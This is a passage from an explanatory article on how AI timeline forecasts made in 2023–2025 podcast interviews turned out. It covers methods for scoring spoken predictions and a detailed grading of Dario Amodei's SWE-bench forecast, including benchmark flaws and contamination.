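# How AI timeline predictions made in 2023–2025 podcast interviews turned out

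## The interviews, the speakers and what they disagreed about

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers, sceptics and heads of AI companies gave many such forecasts in podcast interviews, often with a year or a percentage. They argued most about AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. They also made smaller claims with earlier dates, on topics such as test scores, company revenue and the share of software that machines would write. Many of those dates had passed by December 2026.

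### The shows

A long-form interview is a single conversation, usually one to four hours long, published in full with a transcript. The most important show for AI forecasts was the Dwarkesh Podcast, hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, whose AI episodes from 2023 to 2025 ran from 44 minutes to about four and a half hours. Rob Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that a run of Patel's interviews dominated discussion inside the industry by the autumn of 2025. Wiblin co-hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast with Luisa Rodriguez. The show belongs to an organisation that gives career advice, including on careers in reducing the risks of AI. Lex Fridman, a computer scientist, hosts a more general show of similar length, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appeared on it in November 2024.

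Researchers seldom put dates for human-level AI in their papers, and part of the reason is what they can measure. In August 2023, Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* that he could predict a model's average error at guessing the next word, sometimes to several significant figures, but not when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. A paper can report the trend in that error, but getting from the trend to a year for human-level AI takes a guess, and people guess more freely in conversation.

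Patel also made it easy for guests to guess. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (October 2023), he asked the safety researcher Paul Christiano for a date and immediately added that everyone understood such numbers to be tentative. Christiano offered percentages he had worked out six or nine months earlier. Patel kept asking how they fitted together, and within ten minutes Christiano noticed that his component guesses implied about 60% by 2040, rather than the 40% he had first given. He had no idea which figure he would endorse on reflection and called them all "pretty made up".

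Some of the forecasts had circulated privately first. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner — 2027 AGI, China/US super-intelligence race, & the return of history* (June 2024), Patel said he had learned much of what he knew about AI over dinners with researchers before the recordings, and he wanted it "on the record". Companies keep training details secret, so an employee's spoken estimate was sometimes the best public clue to what the staff expected.

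### What the forecasts were about

Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind, defined AGI in October 2023 as a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people ordinarily do. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder) — 2028 AGI, superhuman alignment, new architectures*, he told Patel that he would compare the machine with humans on a very wide set of tests, then invite people to look for any ordinary mental task at which it still failed. If they found none, he would say that AGI had probably arrived.

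Other speakers put dates on other events, so two speakers can name years far apart and still expect much the same future. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, talked about a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a firm could take on like a new colleague. Amodei came to prefer the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel had set a far higher bar when he asked Christiano about AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. Legg later divided his own term in two, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI handles the mental tasks most people perform, while full AGI also covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. He expected three to six years between them.

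A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. The usual example in 2023 was MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Legg complained that such tests left out video and people's ability to remember a specific thing they heard yesterday. An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Patel's example was organising drinks at the office, where the agent has to invite the right people and order the right food.

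A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Legg's was 2028, and he expected someone to misunderstand it and tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. He said he would have to answer, "Come on, I said 50% chance."

### The speakers

People usually group forecasters by whether their timelines are short or long. Speakers with short timelines expected AGI or its equivalent within about five years of the interview, while those with long timelines expected it to take about ten years or more. Several of the best-known speakers fit these labels only roughly.

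Amodei's timeline counts as short. He thought that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, but warned that it might still be unable to take over AI research or change the economy much. He suspected that those further thresholds would also come "within a few years". Legg's estimate of even odds by 2028 fell exactly on the five-year line. Around 2001 he had become convinced, from Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, and by 2011 he was already publishing a forecast centred on the late 2020s.

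Christiano is harder to place, but "middling" is the fairest description of his timelines. He ran the Alignment Research Center, which was working with the big AI companies to identify when models would become too dangerous to scale further. His figures for the Dyson sphere were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which put his median after 2040 and would, on their own, make him a long-timeline speaker. But he allowed only a couple of years between human-level AI and that feat, and he gave roughly even odds that models would have the necessary intelligence within about four years.

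Aschenbrenner had a short timeline. In June 2024 he expected models as capable as the best experts, working as remote colleagues, by 2027 or 2028. He was slightly more cautious in writing. The abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) describes AGI by 2027 as "strikingly plausible", which is weaker than likely.

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken first appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024, in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. In the episode notes, Patel credited them with much of his knowledge of the field. When they returned in May 2025, both worked at Anthropic, Douglas on reinforcement learning and Bricken on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Bricken told Patel, "Hold us accountable," and Douglas then offered to be judged on a forecast about coding agents over the following year. The pair therefore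 belong with the short-timeline speakers more for the pace of progress they expected than for a date.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, directed the AI Futures Project and consistently predicted short timelines. In April 2025 he and the blogger Scott Alexander launched *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The year in the title was not the group's shared median. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called the story something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario and mentioned a timeline of three to five years. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's pace was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time Rodriguez interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025, his median was 2029.

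Among the doubters, François Chollet had the most fundamental objection. He had created Keras, a widely used machine-learning library, and still worked at Google when he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. The notes to that episode, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, open with his charge that people who expected language models to become AGI were "confusing skill and intelligence". In a later talk, summarised in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributed the apparent progress on some of the models' weak points to brittle fixes by human annotators. His objection is to the method and doesn't by itself imply a date for AGI, so the long-timeline label fits him loosely.

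Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did name a period, 2045 or later. They had run Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and were launching a company called Mechanize when they spoke to Patel in April 2025. Despite this late date, they expected the economy to eventually double every year or two. Erdil and Barnett had discussed some of the same questions in March in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, an episode of Epoch's own podcast.

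Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who by then ran an education start-up, said in October 2025 that agents would need another decade to work properly. Patel had also moved toward longer timelines that summer. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he noted that his guests' estimates ranged from two years to twenty. Drawing on his own attempts to build AI tools for the show, he argued that the models lacked abilities a human employee has. He did not think AGI was "right around the corner", which rejects the two-year forecasts but leaves much of the range open.

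Most of these people had a stake in the answer. Amodei led an AI company and expected the industry's spending on the largest models to rise about a hundredfold. Christiano sat on the trust that would later choose most of Anthropic's board. Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm based on his forecast. By October 2025 it was a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion, and investors who spoke to Fortune (2025) said his early bets showed unusual foresight. He used his interview to launch an essay series that same day, as Kokotajlo did for a scenario and Chollet for a million-dollar prize. The host, Patel, also had personal and financial ties. He called several guests his friends, and he had invested in Mechanize, according to the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025).

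In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Alexander told Patel that people struggle to trust anyone in AI because so many hold stock that gains from the hype. He offered Kokotajlo as the exception, because Kokotajlo had risked millions in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. But the speakers' financial interests don't always match their forecasts. The founders of Mechanize were selling the automation of all work, yet they expected it to take two decades.

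### The disagreement

Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text and is corrected after each guess. "Scaling" means doing this with more computing power and more data. The second stage is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check identifies the successful attempts, and training makes whatever led to them more likely. Douglas gave two examples of such a check, the known answer to a mathematics problem and a set of tests that a program must pass. Each attempt gives the model little information to learn from. Bricken compared this to a chess player who finds out only whether he won. The method suits mathematics and software, where checking is easy, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether an essay is great.

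The speakers disagreed about how widely this recipe would work. In early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel paraphrased an objection that he attributed to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The objection was that a system with the core of human learning would not need specially built practice environments to master Excel or a web browser, so the need for them suggests that something is missing. Patel himself thought the missing piece might be continual learning, the way a new employee improves over months on the job. Amodei replied with an analogy to pre-training. Early models that learned from a narrow range of text coped badly with anything else, but GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the web and began to generalise. He expected reinforcement learning to follow the same course as companies widen the range of tasks. If Amodei is right,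 skill at coding is an early sign of general competence a few years away. If the objection holds, each further skill may need its own expensive training, and success at coding is weak evidence of progress elsewhere. Legg also thought something was missing, namely a new architecture for memory, but he expected a few years of research to supply it.

### How opinion moved, 2023 to 2026

Predicted dates for AGI had been moving earlier for years before the interviews began. Alexander recalled that in 2020 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected AGI around 2050, and that two or three years later they expected it around 2040. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 then set off the boom of 2023, and a lull followed. In June 2024 Patel told Aschenbrenner that none of the past year's models seemed to have clearly surpassed GPT-4. Aschenbrenner agreed that things had been quiet but thought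 the next advance was "in the oven".

In late 2024, OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, described what followed as a great contraction of timelines. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, usually more guarded, said AGI was three to five years away, and Amodei said two to three. *AI 2027* appeared that April and drew enormous attention.

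Enthusiasm faded in the second half of 2025. Enthusiasts had hoped that training models on checkable problems would also make them better at messier work, but it mostly did not. The new models were much better at mathematics and code but still could not reliably book a flight. Wiblin also reported that over two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from letting them think for longer, which companies could not repeat at the same scale without far more chips. By July 2026 he was listing evidence that the effect of longer thinking had been smaller than believed. GPT-5 was in line with the existing trend, but the public saw it as a flop. Over the year the Metaculus forecast for AGI slipped from July 2031 to November 2033. Patel said models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but useful only as slowly as people with long timelines had predicted.

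Then, in December 2025, programmers began using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through its coding tool, Claude Code, and found that they could hand whole projects to it. Karpathy, two months after his remark about a decade, wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." Wiblin had been preparing to explain the pessimism when it lifted. He saw no progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. His best explanation for the change was that more computing power and more reinforcement learning had reduced the errors at each step enough for the models to complete long tasks. In July 2026 he thought the new wave of excitement was still growing.

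The industry's mood swung much more than the technology did. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster from September 2024 onward. It kept that pace through the industry's gloomiest months.

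## How a spoken forecast can be scored

Judging whether a particular speaker was right is a narrower task than judging how the industry felt. It still requires some rules, because people in conversation seldom word a forecast precisely enough for a stranger to check it two years later.

### The parts of a claim

A checkable claim has five parts: the speaker and date, the threshold, the scope, the deadline and the stated confidence. Jessica Taylor (2025), in *2025 in AI predictions*, quotes a claim by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that has nearly all of them. Speaking about coding agents inside Meta, he guessed that AI would write most of the code going toward that work in the next 12 to 18 months, and added that he didn't mean autocomplete. The scope is Meta's own projects. If he hadn't specified it, one reader could check the claim against Meta's whole staff and another against all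 programmers, and they could easily reach opposite verdicts.

"Most of the code" is somewhat ambiguous because it could refer to lines or to effort. Dario Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months is ambiguous in the same way. Taylor marked it "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure, but someone who counts lines might disagree. Removing this kind of ambiguity takes a lot of words. Patel's test for an AI bookkeeper, also in Taylor's list, is that it does his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. That includes chasing receipts across websites, emailing people for missing invoices and submitting the form. If the test were only "AI can do taxes", a tax software company could claim that it had already been met.

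A speaker may give different deadlines for the same forecast within one conversation. About twenty minutes into a November 2024 interview, according to Fridman's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said models would probably score 90% on SWE-bench, a set of real software-engineering tasks, in another year or perhaps less. About two hours later, he guessed they would score at least 90% in another ten months. A model that reached 90% in the eleventh month would meet the first deadline but miss the second, so a fair grader has to keep both statements.

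The date of a statement matters most when the deadline is relative. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". Without the dates, the two statements could be mistaken for a single forecast with no fixed deadline, which could never be proved wrong.

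Unlike the other four parts, confidence doesn't affect whether the event happened, but it does affect how wrong the speaker was.

### The five verdicts

- Hit: the event happened by the deadline.
- Late: the event happened, but after the deadline.
- Miss: the deadline has passed and the event still hasn't happened.
- Open: the deadline is still ahead and the event hasn't happened.
- Unscoreable: the wording is too vague for anyone to tell.

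A forecast that names a year has until the end of that year to come true, so a claim about 2026 that is unfulfilled on 5 December 2026 is still open. A hit is final, but a miss changes to "late" if the predicted event happens after the deadline.

Unlike a forecast that something will happen, a forecast that something will not happen by a deadline cannot come true late. It either fails before the deadline or succeeds when the deadline passes. This difference matters when comparing sceptics with enthusiasts. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of a list of test tasks by the end of the year. If a system had solved a fifth task in November, the prediction would have been wrong, but a fifth in January would not have affected it. Taylor judged the prediction correct.

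### Scoring a probability

If the speaker gave a percentage, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives the form for a yes-or-no event:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 each time. In an example from Taylor's list, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics) during 2025. None did, so the forecast scores 0.6² = 0.36.

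The Brier score is "proper", which means forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a speaker makes ten claims at 70% each and seven come true. The average score is 0.21. Saying 100% every time to sound decisive would have given 0.30, and saying 50% every time would have given 0.25.

The other common measure is the logarithmic score, which *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) traces to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good:

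Logarithmic score = −ln(q)

where q is the probability the speaker gave to whatever actually happened. Lower is again better. The two measures differ mainly in how they treat overconfidence. As *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains, the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities and the logarithmic score on relative ones. A speaker who says 90% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.81, and one who says 99% gets 0.98, which is not much worse. On the logarithmic score the penalty doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6. At 100% it is infinite. This is awkward for podcasts and social media, where people say such things casually. Taylor quotes David Patterson, in 2025, giving "zero chance" to AGI *not* arriving by the end of the next year. If it doesn't, no number of later successes can repair his average.

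*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, so the choice of score can decide who comes out ahead. Suppose two speakers each make five claims, and four of each speaker's claims come true. The first speaker gave every claim a 99% probability, and the second gave every claim 60%. Lower is better on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. Their average Brier scores are 0.196 and 0.200, so the first speaker is barely ahead. Their average logarithmic scores are 0.93 and 0.59, which puts the second far ahead.

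Scoring rules like the Brier score require a probability from the speaker, and most speakers don't give one. A grader can't fix that by deciding that "probably" means 70%, because the score would then partly reflect the grader's choice of number. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* calls the Brier score "inappropriate" for old predictions made without probabilities. The same objection applies to most predictions made in interviews.

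### Scoring a date

For claims with a deadline there is a cruder measure that needs no percentage:

Lateness factor = time the event actually took ÷ time the speaker allowed

A factor of 1 means the event happened exactly on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as the speaker allowed. The reciprocal is a pace, which *AI 2027* later used to grade its own scenario.

In an invented example, a guest gives X a 70% chance of happening within 12 months, and X happens after 17 months. X hadn't happened by the deadline, so o is 0 and the Brier score is 0.7² = 0.49, a clear miss. The logarithmic score is −ln(0.3), or about 1.2. The lateness factor is 17 ÷ 12, or about 1.4, so most people would call the forecast a decent guess. If X had taken five years, the Brier score would still be 0.49, but the lateness factor would be 5.

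A sceptic might have given X only a 10% chance within 12 months and guessed that it would take ten years. The sceptic's Brier score on the 12-month question is 0.01, nearly perfect and far better than the enthusiast's 0.49. But the enthusiast does better on lateness. X took 17 months rather than the sceptic's 120, a factor of 0.14, so it came about seven times sooner than the sceptic expected, while the enthusiast was off by less than half. Both measures are valid, but the Brier score tests whether the speaker was right about what would have happened by a particular date, while the lateness factor tests how well the speaker judged the speed of events. Arguments about AI timelines often go unresolved because each side relies on the measure that favours it.

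Some measures do both jobs. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) describes the Brier and logarithmic scores as insensitive to distance, meaning that probability placed just beside the right answer scores no better than probability placed far from it. The ranked probability score accounts for distance. The grader divides the future into consecutive periods, keeps a running total of the probability the speaker gave to each, and compares that total with 1 if the event had happened by then or 0 if it hadn't. The score is the sum of the squared gaps, so lower is better. Suppose a speaker gives X a 70% chance of arriving in the first year, 20% in the second, 5% in the third and 5% later. The score is about 0.50 if X arrives in the second year and 2.20 if it arrives after the third. This is probably the right way to score a timeline, but it needs a probability for every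 period, and hardly anyone gives that aloud. Even Christiano, who was unusually forthcoming, gave Patel probabilities for only two dates and then doubted both.

The lateness factor has two weaknesses. If the event hasn't happened yet, the factor is only a minimum. A 12-month claim still unfulfilled after 18 months has a factor of at least 1.5, which grows every month. And if the date was a median forecast, like Legg's 2028, a factor above 1 doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong.

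### How other graders have done it

The simplest way to score a forecaster is by hit rate, but this favours dull claims. Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded many futurists, notes that the economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan mostly did this by taking the safe side against people with wild opinions. This is useful, but Luu says it will never give anyone early warning of a big change.

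Arb Research, a small research firm, graded predictions on difficulty as well as correctness. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, describes it in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He wanted people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it, so he googled the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and ignored the fiction. Graders gave each prediction 0 if it was unambiguously wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was unambiguously right. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) through 3 (speculative but in line with the trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). By Karnofsky's count, Asimov got about half right, often on hard questions.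 Heinlein got closer to 35% right, and some of those predictions were easy, such as the absence of time travel. Karnofsky deliberately left out how confident the writers were, because he wanted to know whether they had sometimes been right about things that weren't obvious and considered their awareness of their own uncertainty a separate question.

Arb multiplies the two grades to get a score it calls "smartness". *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) applied the same grid to Kokotajlo's 2021 essay sketching the years 2022 to 2026. Of 35 predictions for the first three years, 19 were completely right. Average smartness was 3.37, compared with 2.50 for Asimov, but Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

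Multiplying the scores rewards bold claims. A near miss on a claim of difficulty 5 earns 5 points, more than the 4 for a fully correct claim at the level of expert consensus. A wrong claim earns nothing, however bold it was. The product may therefore suit a reader looking for insight, but it's a poor guide to whose predicted dates to use for planning.

Graders also disagree about individual cases. When Spicer had a language model repeat part of Arb's scoring of Asimov's predictions, it matched the original score on 7 of 10. For Kokotajlo's essay, the model's correctness grades differed from the human grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The human had spent about an hour grading, mostly by intuition.

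The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them itself a year later as hits, partials or misses. A partial is right in direction but fails on some condition, such as the size of the event or the company involved. Of 69 graded forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The score is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial earns half a point. The half point usually makes little difference, but it raises the score for the 2025 forecasts, which had two hits, five partials and three misses, from 20% to 45%. The report advises readers to treat partials with suspicion.

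Their misses are mostly about timing. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within the year. They graded this a miss, though spending later passed that level. In 2018 they expected access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms to become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, which took until about 2022. Under the five verdicts, that forecast is late, with a lateness factor of roughly 4. Calling it a miss would group it with forecasts that were wrong about the direction. Up to the 2024 edition, they did best on industry (75% with half credit) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38% each, on four forecasts apiece).

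Taylor's yearly lists are even looser. She collects a convenience sample of predictions, favouring specific ones about the near future, and writes a short verdict beside each when it comes due, such as "False, but close". These verdicts keep detail that a numerical score would lose, but they are hard to compare or average.

### What distorts the record

The same predictions can get very different scores depending on how strictly they are graded. Peter Diamandis credited a list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions with 86% accuracy, but Luu graded them as written and got 7%. Luu also graded nine predictions by the programmer Steve Yegge, and got about 50% as written and between seven and eight out of nine when they only had to be roughly right in direction.

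Hedges cause much of this. Arb's graders marked some statements that a thing "may well" happen as unambiguously right. Luu would have excluded them because a "may" can't turn out false. He also objected that Karnofsky had dropped near misses from the totals, since a near miss is still a miss. Luu is right about "may", because the speaker gets credit if the thing happens and can't be marked wrong if it doesn't. Cautious speakers can give a percentage instead. "I think", "I'd guess" and "probably" can be marked right or wrong because they commit the speaker to more likely than not, but they don't give the specific probability that a Brier score needs.

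The opposite problem is that a forecast can lose its caveats when people repeat it. When Fridman asked Amodei for a date for powerful AI, Amodei predicted that people would crop out his doubts and repeat the years. He said that if you extrapolate the curves, "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027", but he didn't fully believe the extrapolation and thought a mild delay most likely. He could still imagine worlds in which it didn't happen for a hundred years, though their number was shrinking. His forecast was a date a little after 2027, or perhaps within it, with no percentage attached, which is a different claim from "AI CEO says 2026". However, Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, so the company itself was willing to make the simpler claim.

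The choice of which claims to collect can also bias the results. Taylor warns that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive, so a list of notable predictions will contain many overestimates, whatever the field as a whole believed. Forecasters' own lists have the opposite bias. Luu found that futurists commonly make many predictions and count only the successes. Recording every dated claim in a whole transcript, including the unremarkable ones, addresses both problems but is tedious.

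A subtler bias arises when forecasts are scored before their deadlines. Suppose ten well-calibrated speakers each give a 50% chance to a different event by 2030, so about five of the events will happen in time. If two have happened by December 2026, those two count as hits and the other eight claims are still open. Anyone who counts only settled claims will find a hit rate of 100% instead of 50%. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) analyses this effect and recommends using only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, even if that means discarding some that have already come true. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) removed 35 events from a set of Metaculus forecasts for this reason. AI questions show the same pattern. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that only 7 of 41 date questions had resolved, 6 of them early. Those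 early resolutions can't prove that forecasters were too slow, because most of the questions were still open.

Interviews add a bias in the other direction. A forecast of AGI within two years can be proved wrong long before a forecast of AGI by 2045, so at any given moment speakers with short timelines have more failed predictions. Both biases can be reduced by leaving early hits out of any hit rate until their deadlines pass and by comparing speakers on forecasts with similar time horizons.

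The last distortion is hindsight. Once graders know the outcome, they will interpret a phrase like "most code" in whichever way suits their opinion of the speaker. The State of AI Report guards against this by never editing a prediction after publication. A grader working from a transcript can take a similar precaution by writing down the threshold in the speaker's own words before looking up what happened, and by giving two verdicts if the words support two readings. Arb's difficulty grades are especially vulnerable to hindsight, because someone grading in 2025 has to remember what seemed obvious in 2021, before ChatGPT.

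### A claim nobody can score yet

Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer, never uses the phrase "dead end" in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, although he supposedly predicted in September 2025 that language models are one. The phrase comes from the title, Patel's introduction and a chapter heading. Sutton argues that a model trained to imitate text is "starting in the wrong place" because it has no goal, and so no way to tell a right action from a wrong one. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to do much better and eventually to supersede those built on human knowledge, as he believes has happened repeatedly in AI.

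The claim has a clear speaker and date, but it has no deadline, no probability, and no threshold that Sutton and Patel could have agreed on. Patel suggested that companies would start from a language model and add learning from experience. If that worked, Patel could credit the language model as the foundation, while Sutton could credit the learning from experience. Success in mathematics wouldn't settle the question either. When Patel brought up gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. The claim therefore can't be scored, though that doesn't count against the argument. It could be scored if Sutton said, for instance, that by 2035 the strongest systems would no longer begin by training on human text.

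Sutton came closer to that in a 2025 remark on Taylor's list, which gave language models a decade at most as "representative of the leading edge". Taylor files it under 2035. "Representative" is loose, but the remark at least has a date by which it can be checked. The Patel conversation doesn't make it an interview forecast, though, because he didn't bring it up there. A forecast first made in an essay, a post, a speech or elsewhere outside an interview counts only if the speaker repeated or defended it in one. *AI 2027* qualifies because Kokotajlo and Alexander defended it to Patel at length. The rule has the real drawback of excluding some well-worded written forecasts, but it stops a grader from searching years of a talkative person's posts for the worst line.

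## Predicted benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are the easiest predictions in these interviews to grade. The threshold is a number, a program usually does the marking, and companies publish results on a known date, so there is no dispute over the meaning of a phrase like "most of the code". A grader still needs to know which version of the test the speaker meant and how the testers ran it. EconoTimes (2026) reported an extreme example from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the model has to work out unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different setup, so the choice of setup would determine whether a prediction of 90% was correct.

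A correct forecast of a benchmark score also doesn't show whether the model is useful at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own operations. None of them met its standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of benchmark results.

### Amodei's forecast for SWE-bench

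Amodei told Fridman in November 2024 that Anthropic's latest model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 50% on SWE-bench. The best score at the start of the year had been 3 or 4%. He projected from that rise that scores would reach 90% in another year, and later in the conversation he said another ten months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark works. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of those tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model must pass every test to get credit for the task.

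The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and included many unfair tasks, such as ones whose tests rejected correct fixes. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed. This became the version that companies usually quoted.

Amodei didn't say which version he meant, and at another point he said Anthropic measured the same thing with internal benchmarks. His 50% fits Verified, where the best score was 55% soon afterwards. His 3% can't come from Verified, which didn't exist at the start of 2024. Unless both figures came from an internal test, part of the ten-month rise probably came from the switch to a fairer set of tasks, which would make the trend he was extending too steep. Verified is still the sensible benchmark for checking his prediction, because companies kept publishing scores on it into 2026.

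A few weeks after the interview, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 71.7%, according to Epoch AI. Progress then slowed sharply. The record was 74.9% around August 2025 and 80.9% at the end of the year. It was therefore at least nine points short of 90% when Amodei's deadlines passed in September and November. Anthropic published the first score above 90% on 7 April 2026, 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. Its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8%. By June the best score was 95.5%, which R&D World (2026) lists for Claude Mythos 5.

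It therefore took 17 months to pass 90%, only five months past the one-year deadline and seven months past the ten-month deadline. The lateness factor is about 1.4 (17 ÷ 12) for the one-year deadline and 1.7 for the ten-month deadline.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores six weeks before Anthropic announced its 93.9%, because it no longer trusted them. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They judged that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a capable human. In one task, the hidden tests require a function with a particular name that the task description never mentions, so a programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

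OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the answers in training. The tasks come from public code, which companies use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks.

These findings make any score above 90% look odd. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the test, are flawed. If none of them can be passed fairly, the highest fair score is about 84%. Mythos Preview solved roughly 470 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, as a very good programmer sometimes could, or memorized them. Epoch AI mentions separate analyses that put the share of faulty tasks at only 5 to 10%, which would raise the highest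 fair score to between 90 and 95%.

Anthropic checked for memorisation by having a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the chance that the solver had copied from memory, ignoring any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. It then dropped every task on which any of the compared models looked suspicious. With a strict filter, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by 3.5 points at most. Mythos Preview's score was about the same with or without the suspicious tasks, although Anthropic concedes that the model had probably memorised some of the harder ones. Anthropic was checking its own product with its own model, and it calls its detectors imperfect. Even so, leaked answers don't easily explain a 13-point jump over Opus 4.6, because the older model had also been trained on some of them.

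The verdict stays "late" because Amodei forecast a score and models later reached it. He was more cautious about what the score would mean. He thought a model that reached 100% without over-training on the test would show a serious gain in programming ability, and that one scoring 90 or 95% could do "a significant fraction" of software engineering on its own. He gave no deadline for the second claim and didn't specify the fraction, so nobody can judge whether it came true.

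OpenAI first recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tests reject correct work, as on Verified, and others accept incomplete fixes, so the faults can lower or raise a score.

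### Why scores creep up and then leap

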